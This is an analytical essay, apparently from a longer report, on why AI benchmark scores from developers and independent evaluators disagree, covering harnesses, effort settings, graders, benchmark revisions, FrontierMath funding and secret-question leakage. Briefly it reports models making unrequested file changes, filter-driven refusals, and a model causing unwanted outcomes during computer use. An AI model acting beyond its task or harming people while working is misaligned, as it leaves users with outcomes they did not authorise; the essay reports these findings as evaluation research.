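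Reporting only the best configuration's score also reintroduces selection bias. OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning reasoning effort. If five effort levels were equally good, the highest of five independent scores would be 1.16 standard errors too high on average. In practice, effort levels differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best one is real, but the table doesn't show how much.

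### Meta's rule for its rivals

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* is unusually explicit about how Meta chose the scores it reported for rival models. Meta compared its first Muse Spark model with one leading model each from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Where it could, it ran each rival model through the developer's public interface and reported either that result or the developer's published score, whichever was higher. It set every model to its highest reasoning effort.

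This protects rivals that have published their own scores from mistakes Meta could easily make in its runs. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model has to give the coordinates of a button or menu on a screen. Meta had to read Gemini's answers with the vertical coordinate first, as Google's documentation specifies. A tester who read them in the other order would have marked correct answers wrong. Meta suspected that xAI's Grok 4.2 used yet another coordinate system and left its result out.

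The rule also gives rivals a small advantage by chance, because the higher of two equally good measurements is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. If each run has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is typical for GPQA, this adds about 0.8 points to the rival's score.

Other biases remain. Meta still chooses which benchmarks appear in the table and which version of its own model to test. If a rival used a special prompt or an altered test to raise its published score, the raised score also appears in Meta's table.

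More importantly, the rule doesn't cover coding and agent benchmarks. For these, Meta reports the rival's published score and runs the test itself only if there isn't one. When Meta uses a published score, the table compares models run in different harnesses. Meta tested Muse Spark on SWE-bench Verified with a command line and a file-editing tool, averaged 15 attempts per problem, and repaired the tests for five problems. Those repairs can change a score by at most one point out of 100, but the harness can change it by much more.

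When no published score exists, Meta tests the rival model in the framework it uses for its own models. It warns that the tools and instructions may not suit other companies' models, so these scores may understate what those models can do. Any bias probably favours Meta. The rule therefore protects rivals best on short questions, where the setup matters least, and does little to protect them on agent tests.

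### Four DeepSWE scores that were not one experiment

Four companies launched models in the first days of September 2026, and all four published a score on DeepSWE. The benchmark, from the company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks based on 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so their solutions are less likely to be in training data. Marie collected the four scores:

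| Model | Score | What is known about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% | Average of five runs at maximum effort |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% | Datacurve's leaderboard lists the model at 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% | Best result at any effort level |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | Maximum effort in the harness mini-swe-agent |

The details for Meta and the leaderboard come from the blog of a company called Tenten, which described Meta's newer methodology. Like Google, Meta took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the leaderboard. The runs differed in ways that the companies only partly disclosed, so Marie rejects the conclusion a reader would draw from these figures alone, that Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was far behind.

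Even in a single controlled experiment, these averages alone couldn't have separated the top three models. The three models are 1.7 points apart, or about two tasks out of 113. For a model that solves 74% of tasks, one run has a standard error of about 4 points, and averaging several runs removes only part of that error.

Google reads too much into such gaps when it claims, in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, that Gemini 3.8 Flash outperforms most larger frontier models on DeepSWE at a fraction of the cost. Zeeb (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, reproduces the table behind this claim, in which Gemini is 0.3 points behind Claude Opus 5 and one point, or about one task, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim about cost is much better supported, because Opus 5 costs nearly seven times as much per token, though Gemini 3.8 Flash may use more tokens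 on hard tasks.

An independent test ranked two OpenAI models in the opposite order from OpenAI's own results. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and measured 68% on DeepSWE, compared with 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol. The harness, the effort level and chance could all have contributed to the six-point gap between the two Astra results, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, and notes that results may differ slightly from those of its consumer product.

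Anthropic explains Fable 5.1's low score differently. It read the transcripts of failed attempts and found that the model sometimes did more than an ambiguous task required, for example by checking inputs and raising errors. Anthropic argues that this work was valid but failed the hidden tests because they were often written with a single solution in mind. Epoch AI says the tests check a program's observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation. Both descriptions can be true, since an unexpected error message is observable behaviour. But Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks this affected, and its Opus 5 scored about 74% on the same tests.

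### One model with several scores

The September tables also give conflicting figures for models that hadn't changed. This table shows what the four companies reported for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's figures come from Marie and Google's from Zeeb.

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | – | 26.9% | 50.3% |
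| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | – | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 62.6% | 65.7% | – |

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. An agent must complete a workflow in a simulated company, such as updating customer records and notifying the right team, while following the company's rules. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives credit for a task only if the agent meets every requirement. Scores typically vary by no more than about 1% between runs, so a difference between 26.9% and 50.3% can't be due to chance.

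Different scoring methods can probably explain why Meta's figures for Opus 5 and Sol differ from Zapier's. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a version of the test on Zapier's private tasks and reports the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any rules. An agent that meets eight of a task's ten objectives and breaks no rules gets 80% of the credit from Artificial Analysis and none on Zapier's leaderboard. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% under Artificial Analysis's method and about 17% under Zapier's. Meta's figures are in the range that the more generous method produces, so Meta may have taken them from Artificial Analysis, but this isn't confirmed.

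A similar difference affects GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 met 83.4% of the grading criteria without tools, while Google's table lists the same model at 37.0%. Both numbers are correct, but Google counted only answers that met every criterion.

The companies tested models on different OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The benchmark has 108 tasks on a real computer desktop, and Epoch AI reports that skilled people take a median of about 1.6 hours per task. The grader checks about 27 points per task, and the table shows the average share of credit earned. If only perfectly completed tasks count, Opus 5's score in Anthropic's test falls from 75.4% to 39.6%.

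Anthropic used the August 2026 version of the tasks with later corrections from the benchmark's makers. It also included further corrections to the setup and grading, which it had reported to the makers. It reran its older models on this corrected version and warned readers not to compare the results with earlier ones. OpenAI declined to use Anthropic's figure because of these changes. It used an offline subset of the August tasks and took Opus 5's score from a run by the benchmark's makers. The reason for Meta's lower figure isn't known.

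These choices affect which model appears to lead. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline subset, which puts it ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's table. It would have trailed if OpenAI had printed Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5, but that comparison would have been worse because Anthropic's score comes from different tasks. A mismatched comparison can hurt the company that publishes it. Google printed Anthropic's 75.4% beside 59.0% for its own Gemini 3.8 Flash, an apparent gap of 16.4 points. With Meta's figure for Opus 5, the gap would have been 9.3 points.

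### How much the hidden inputs matter

To measure the effect of one input, a tester has to hold the others constant. Companies rarely publish experiments that do this, but their documents contain pairs of scores that come close. One of the clearest pairs comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models.

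The table lists this pair and seven others. In some rows, more than the named input differed, so the gap is only a rough estimate of that input's effect.

| Input | Test and model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard) | 100% (adapted) |
| Turn limit | ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% (300 turns) | 11.5% (fewer limits) |
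| Safeguards | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 55.8% (full) | 60.9% (relaxed) |
| Failed runs | Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% (counted as wrong) | 79.9% (Anthropic's own runs) |
| Reasoning effort | CursorBench, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.0% (medium) | 73.4% (maximum) |
| Tools | Chartography, Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% (none) | 86.2% (code and image cropping) |
| Form of documents | OfficeQA Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 57.9% (images) | 67.1% (extracted text) |
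| Grader | HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% (GPT-5.4) | 62.1% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The choice of harness on ARC-AGI-3 can change which company leads. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, about 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra in the same harness and 21 points below Astra in the adapted harness.

OpenAI's September table, which showed GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, had the same problem. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra to match real use better, and that the changes weren't aimed at this test in particular. It didn't name the settings. Even if Astra's score fell as much in the standard setup as its successor's did, Astra would still be about 40 points ahead of Opus 5, so the changed settings may have inflated the lead but probably don't account for all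 of it.

**Limits on time and turns.** A limit on turns (rounds of action and response) can lower a score, as a tight time limit did for GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on recent browser vulnerabilities, which OpenAI calls an artifact of a 300-turn limit that paying users wouldn't face. OpenAI's main table still lists the 5.5%, and only a footnote gives the 11.5% Sol scored without that limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, so the limit accounts for little of its lead over Sol.

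Testers sometimes remove a benchmark's time limit. Anthropic removed the usual six-hour limit from ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its code. OpenAI also removed the time limit from ExploitGym, a security test, and states that its models are fast enough that the limit matters little.

A safety filter can lower a model's score, just as faulty serving software did for Kimi K2. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has more filters that block risky work in biology and security. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for any task that the filters interrupted. On other tests, a different Claude model took over when a filter interrupted a task, so a few of the answers credited to Fable came partly from that model.

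A column in a comparison table can contain results from two products. OpenAI put Mythos's scores in the Fable columns for ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro, which it explained in a footnote, but used Fable's own lower score for Terminal-Bench 4.0. The five-point gap between Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is about twice its standard error, so some of it may be chance.

**Failed runs.** The software that runs a test sometimes breaks before the model has done anything. On Toolathlon, a test of office and data work with hundreds of tools, this happened in 11 of the 324 leaderboard runs for Claude Opus 4.8. The leaderboard counts these runs as wrong answers. When Anthropic excluded them, its scores matched the leaderboard's to within run-to-run noise.

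**Reasoning effort.** More reasoning usually raises a score, but not always. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 47% on a test of banking support at its second-highest effort setting and 52% at its highest. On FrontierCode, however, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. FrontierCode fails any answer that changes files outside the task, and at higher effort the model more often added unrequested documentation or made other small changes. Running every model at maximum effort would have understated Fable 5.1's score on this test.

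**Prompt.** On FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, and printed the full instruction in a footnote. Anthropic had found that asking for brevity reduced Fable 5.1's unwanted changes, but it reported the score from the official prompt. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 64.5% to 63.6% on the larger set of tasks. OpenAI took the instruction from its coding product and didn't optimise it for the test. But it didn't publish a score without the instruction, so readers can't tell whether Astra would have led if both models had been given the same prompt.

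**Grader.** When the grader is a language model, changing it can change every score. Anthropic cites a finding from DRACO, a test of research reports, that the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the models in the same order. That stable order helps readers compare models only if every model has the same grader. OpenAI reports a score of 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than that with Anthropic's grader and lower with OpenAI's. Each company used one of its own models as the grader, and neither company's document shows which grader was closer to a physician's judgement.

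**Revision of the benchmark.** Testers often repair faulty items, which improves the test but makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics test, and dropped 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks. In BenchCAD, it fixed a typo in the instructions that had swapped all four camera positions. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated checks, so a model may score differently on the two versions.

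### A benchmark on which the scores agree

Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows that such large disagreements are avoidable. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's runs and 51.8% on the public leaderboard, while Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%, all in the Claude Code harness. OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis measured 56%. None of these pairs differs by more than 2.5 points.

Anthropic attributes the stability partly to changes in the benchmark. The benchmark's makers lengthened the time limits and gave some tasks more memory and processing power, so small differences between testers' computers matter less. Anthropic also found that differences between harnesses had less effect than before. The testers also used the same tasks and scoring rule on this benchmark and, for the Claude models, the same product. They used different tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and probably different scoring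 rules on AutomationBench.

### Should every model have the same setup?

Running every model in the same harness can still favour one of them, as Meta acknowledges about its own harness. There is also a good argument for testing each model in the setup its developer recommends, because that is how customers will use it.

To compare how often models caused harm while using a computer, OpenAI tested them all in the same generic harness, without the protections that its products normally include. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unwanted outcomes in 22.0% of the tests, but only 4.3% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. The higher figure is useful for comparing the models, but it greatly overstates the risk to a customer who has the reviewer switched on.

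The argument for a common setup is that without one, nobody knows what caused a difference in scores. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points by using a harness called SWE-agent, without changing the model. If one company spends months on its harness and another spends a week, the difference between their scores partly reflects that work.

A researcher comparing training methods needs a common harness, while a company buying a coding assistant should compare finished products and their prices. The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis helps with product comparisons by testing models in their makers' own products. GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code tied at 62 points, and Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's Muse Code scored 54. Muse Spark had the highest DeepSWE score at launch, but Meta had measured it in a different harness, and the index includes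 other tests besides DeepSWE.

Testing every model in the same setup can also be realistic. Cursor, which sells a programming tool that works with many companies' models, tests them all in the version of the tool its customers use. For those customers, CursorBench compares both the models and the products. The benchmark is less informative for someone who plans to use Claude Code or Codex.

Publishing a model's scores in both an unfamiliar setup and a suitable one costs more but avoids much of the dispute. GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, show readers how the model performs in each. When a table compares a new model in a tuned setup with rivals in a standard one, readers can't tell how much of the new model's lead comes from the tuning.

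### Proposed repairs

Error bars are the simplest improvement. Anthropic gives standard errors of about 2 points for its Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores and about 4 for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. A given model solves two thirds of the science tasks nearly always or almost never, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs would hardly reduce it.

Error bars show only how much a score could vary by chance. On AutomationBench, the scores of 26.9% and 50.3% could both have narrow error bars that are far apart. A reader might conclude that one tester had made a mistake, when the two had probably measured different things.

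Testers can address this problem by disclosing their configuration, and better still by also publishing the logs of each run. Toolathlon released complete records of eight models' attempts. Anthropic replayed these records to check that its own version of the test gave the same scores, and could trace a gap of three to four points to the failed runs. Without the records, the gap would have looked like a real disagreement about the models' capabilities. *Every Eval Ever* proposes a common format for results, which would make such checks easier because testers would record their settings in the same way.

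Even a fully disclosed test may not be repeatable. DRACO used Gemini 3 Pro as its main grader, which Google no longer offers. Anthropic kept the published instructions and formula but had to use a Claude model as the grader, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the originals. Companies also retire the models they test, and outsiders can't use OpenAI's research environment.

Ganhotra proposes documenting the benchmark as well as the run. Every score would come with an audit trail that includes the results of any task review, requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't mention, checks for leaked items, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro to be broken but didn't publish which tasks it meant, so other testers couldn't recalculate their scores without them.

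Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't explain what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. A company could describe its review process and error rates without revealing the questions. Outsiders would still have to trust the description, but they would know what the company was claiming.

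In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, that addresses some of the same issues. It advises testers to measure uncertainty, share the details of their evaluations and limit their claims to what the results support. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether developers and customers ask testers to follow it.

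Much of the information needed to understand the September tables was already public, but it did not appear beside the scores. Anthropic described its changes to OSWorld 2.0 deep in a long system card, and Google's table repeated the 75.4% beside a score from a different run. Ganhotra's requirement that the audit trail accompany the score would help. For AutomationBench, a row label such as "all requirements met" or "share of objectives met" would probably have been enough to stop readers from comparing 26.9% with 50.3%.

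## What independent evaluators add, and what they keep hidden

An independent evaluator can run every model on the same tasks with the same scoring rule, which avoids most of the mismatches in companies' tables. For example, Anthropic announced a GPQA-Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs of the same benchmark. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap on identical questions, and Epoch AI attributes it to differences in settings. Most developers' GPQA scores are much closer to Epoch AI's, which readers could not know without independent tests.

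Evaluators make choices of their own, though, and some of them keep their questions secret.

### How the main evaluators produce a score

Epoch AI runs its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It gives the model no standing instructions and uses the default temperature of each model's API, the interface that other programs use to call the model. For most of these tests, anyone can read the full record of a run, including how the grader marked each answer. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks that feed its combined index of ability. Epoch AI runs only 13 of them itself and takes the other scores from outside leaderboards.

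Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The company runs some agent tests in its own open-source harness, Stirrup, and others in mini-swe-agent. Language models do much of the grading. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades three of the nine tests, including GDP.pdf. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, each judgement comes from one of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which reduces any advantage a model might get from being graded by a related one.

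Even on multiple-choice questions, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI can mark the same answer differently. Both ask the model to finish with a line such as "Answer: C". If that line is missing, Artificial Analysis searches the text for eight looser patterns, while Epoch AI gives no credit. Under Epoch AI's rule, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA-Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, tests models on its own ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first two versions, the model receives a puzzle and must answer with a grid, without using tools. In the third, the model acts inside small games, and the foundation reports separate scores for a standard harness and one that uses the developer's own features. The foundation runs each test once and spends at most $10,000 on it. Commercial developers qualify only if their API brings in more than $10 million a month, because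 the foundation expects companies with that many customers to be under pressure to build generally useful models.

Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI companies, publishes a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam. It built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, using questions from nearly 1,000 specialists who competed for $500,000 in prizes. Academic groups also run leaderboards, such as XLANG Lab's for OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI republishes those results along with each run's reasoning setting, tools, step limit and estimated cost.

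| Evaluator | Harness | Items | Grader | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Inspect, with the same settings for all models | Public sets such as GPQA-Diamond; FrontierMath is almost all secret | Mostly code | Philanthropic grants, with some commissioned work |
| Artificial Analysis | Stirrup, mini-swe-agent or the benchmark's own software | Some public, some private | Code and language models | Sells advice and custom testing |
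| ARC Prize | Its own open-source harnesses | Mostly hidden for official scores | Code | Donations, including from AI companies |
| Scale AI (Humanity's Last Exam) | A plain prompt | Public | A language model | Sells data and testing to AI companies |

### Money from the companies under test

An evaluator can run a test independently of a developer and still depend on the industry for money. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and supplied computing credits. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result, 2% on the hardest problems. The payment evidently didn't lead to a flattering score, but one case is little evidence of what happens when an evaluator relies on such payments for years.

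ARC Prize names all its donors and promises not to delay or change results at their request. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public. Staff and board members who have shares in a developer, or a job offer from one, take no part in decisions about testing its models. Three outside academics review the foundation's policy, but they don't check every result.

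Artificial Analysis has a "mystery shopper" policy of registering accounts that don't reveal who is testing, according to the podcast notes in Audible's *Artificial Analysis*. This makes it harder for a company to give evaluators a better model than its customers get.

Scale AI's position is more awkward because Meta bought a large stake in it, and its customers include Meta's rivals. *Neutral Human Evaluation for AI Safety*, by the investment research firm Sacra, points out that these customers hand over prompts, test sets and examples of their models' failures. Some moved work elsewhere after Meta's investment because they worried that a rival would learn their plans. Readers of Scale AI's leaderboards also have to consider whether it will treat all the companies it ranks alike when one of them is a part owner, although no evidence of unequal treatment has come to light.

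### What readers lose when questions are secret

Humanity's Last Exam asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, element 118. In his lecture on evaluation, Lambert points out that this is wrong in three ways. Oganesson is predicted to be a solid at room temperature and, unlike a noble gas, to react with other substances. It also isn't terrestrial, since laboratories have made only about five atoms of it, the first in 2002. A model gets credit only if it guesses the trick the question's writer had in mind, so it gets none for answering radon.

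Outsiders could find this mistake because the question and answer are public. If both had been secret, readers would have seen only a slightly lower score for the models that knew more chemistry. They also could not have found a grader that rejected correct answers, as CORE-Bench's grader did.

Until March 2025, Scale AI offered rewards to people who reported serious errors in the exam. The exam's makers later worked with outside researchers to produce HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with this set in October 2026.

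Scores on public questions are easier to inflate, however. In 2024, ARC Prize ran earlier competition entries on a new hidden set of puzzles. Its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* shows that icecuber, a program from 2020, scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the hidden ones. Part of this drop occurred because the public puzzles were easier, and general models such as GPT-4o also lost a third to nearly half of their scores. But a table of public scores alone would have shown icecuber close to the best entry, which scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the hidden one.

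An evaluator can give some evidence that secret questions are sound without revealing them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. If ordinary people independently reach the official answer, the puzzle is probably clear and the answer correct. This check works poorly for research mathematics, where very few people can solve a given problem.

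### OpenAI, FrontierMath and the o3 score

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems.

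Readers of the original announcement didn't know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after a contractor complained online. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract had never prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

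OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems, when no other model had reached 2%. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the score couldn't be checked on Epoch AI's set of 50 problems with withheld solutions because Epoch AI was still preparing that set the following month. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025. The o3 model available to customers scored about 10%.

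Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or allowed more computation for each answer, or that the scores may have differed because OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained those 180 problems, a model that solved only the same 45 would still have scored over 15%.

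The evidence for the other explanations is better. When OpenAI presented o3, research chief Mark Chen said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The model also changed before its release. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the preview version scored 76% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. The released model scored 53% at medium effort. OpenAI's December figure for FrontierMath may therefore have been accurate, but for a model and a budget that customers never had.

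None of this settles whether access to the problems helped OpenAI, but later results offer a weak test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 hardest private problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. If access had helped, the model would be expected to solve a larger share of the 28. But with only eight solved problems, a split this uneven could easily arise by chance, and the result concerns a later model than o3.

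Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It also aims to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give companies equal access. In November 2025, it raised the token limit for each attempt tenfold, to one million, because models were increasingly running out.

The largest correction was to the problems. Epoch AI originally estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a final count in June of 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. So for a year and a half, FrontierMath had been more useful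 for ranking models than for measuring how much research mathematics they could do.

Almost all the faulty problems were secret, so outsiders couldn't have found the errors. Publishing a problem lets outsiders check it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. One of the ten public problems in the easier tiers was also misstated, and Epoch AI corrected it only in January 2026, almost a year after the date of that public set. Several models had solved the problem as written and received no credit.

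### How secret questions leak

To test a model on a secret question, an evaluator has to put both on the same computer. In ARC Prize's annual competition, contestants submit programs that run without internet access, so the most closely guarded puzzles never leave the foundation's control. But companies that sell access to a model rarely hand over its weights, so the evaluator has to send them the questions.

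ARC Prize therefore calls the set it uses for commercial models "semi-private". It requires developers to agree not to keep any data from the test, and it turns off web search because a model's search queries could reveal the puzzles. ARC Prize still expects some leakage over time, so it monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles. If models had practised only on the public puzzles, a narrowing gap could mean that the semi-private ones had leaked. It could also mean that models could now solve nearly everything in both sets.

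The arrangement broke down in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, under its policy on misuse, required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its official tests, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports, and other evaluators held back their private questions. This limited what outsiders could learn about Anthropic's best public model for three months, until the company revised its terms in September. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a new system that gives business customers the same privacy they would have if Anthropic kept no data.

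Evaluators can sometimes send questions to a company other than the model's developer. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, through the hosting company Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own service. The model did equally well on public benchmarks through both services, but Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems in the easier tiers. The smaller sample makes the score's standard error about 1.7 times as large.

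Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't prevent developers from training models on similar ones. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. Anthropic hasn't explained the model's large gain on that benchmark. On Witness, one researcher's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, so its advantage on ARC-AGI-3 may partly depend on that test's format. The two tests also differ in other ways, which could explain some of the difference in results.

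### Why a score may be impossible to repeat

A model's name doesn't always identify what an evaluator tested. When Fable 5's safety filters flagged a prompt, the model either refused or the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Vals AI, a testing company, therefore published two scores. On GPQA-Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 94th with 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its index. Anthropic could adjust the filters at any time. It also withdrew the model after the first tests, so outsiders couldn't repeat them while it was unavailable.

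Vals AI's two scores are useful to different readers. A biologist who wants to use Fable 5 should know how often it refuses. Someone tracking what Anthropic can build needs a score without the filters, and outsiders couldn't measure that.

Faults in a company's service also affect results. In one Epoch AI run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, calls for 21 of 290 FrontierMath problems failed repeatedly, and those problems counted as wrong. A later run did not have these failures. Artificial Analysis retries a failed call up to 30 times and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted, so the two evaluators can get different scores from the same unreliable service.

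Indexes also change. Artificial Analysis released nine versions of its index between January and November 2026, and three newly added tests made up 40% of version 5.0. These changes keep the index useful, because models eventually solve nearly all of an old test. For its physics test, CritPt, Artificial Analysis now counts only 40 of the 70 problems, after removing those that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. But a model's score can fall several points between versions even if the model hasn't changed, so scores are comparable only within one version.

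Artificial Analysis has also twice had to replace a grader because Google was retiring the model. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the graders on three tests. It reports that scores in the updated index rose slightly, while the ranking stayed largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Cost limits how often anyone can test models independently. By the estimate Lambert cites, a thorough run of a modern agent suite costs over $100,000, so few universities or nonprofits can repeat one for every new model. ARC Prize's $10,000 limit wouldn't have covered one puzzle at o3's highest setting. ARC Prize also runs each test only once, which leaves all the run-to-run noise in the score. Secret tests add to the expense because the evaluator has to run every model itself, as Lambert argued in *Evaluations*, a 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter.

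### Designs that try to combine secrecy and checking

Evaluators have several ways to keep questions out of training data while letting outsiders check part of the work.

| Design | Example | What an outsider can confirm | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set | ARC Prize's official scores | The software, and how the model does on public puzzles | The hidden questions and answers, and that developers keep no data |
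| Rotating items | A new version of ARC-AGI about once a year | Old questions and marks, if the evaluator publishes them later | Current questions |
| Released samples | The 12 public FrontierMath problems | The format, and the quality of the samples | That the other problems are as good |
| Verified run | Open-source entries that ARC Prize tests itself | The entry's code and its public score | The hidden score |
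| Unsolved problems | FrontierMath: Open Problems | That a published solution is correct | How the model produced it |
| Secure joint computation | Tests in sealed hardware | That a known program produced the score from fixed files | The quality of the questions |

Even a small released sample can reveal a lot if the evaluator picks it at random, rather than for its clarity, and experts check it carefully. If 5% of all FrontierMath problems were faulty, as Epoch AI first estimated, a check of ten random problems would have a 60% chance of finding no faults. With 42% faulty, that chance would be only 0.4%. A few days of expert work might therefore have exposed the high fault rate long before the 2026 review.

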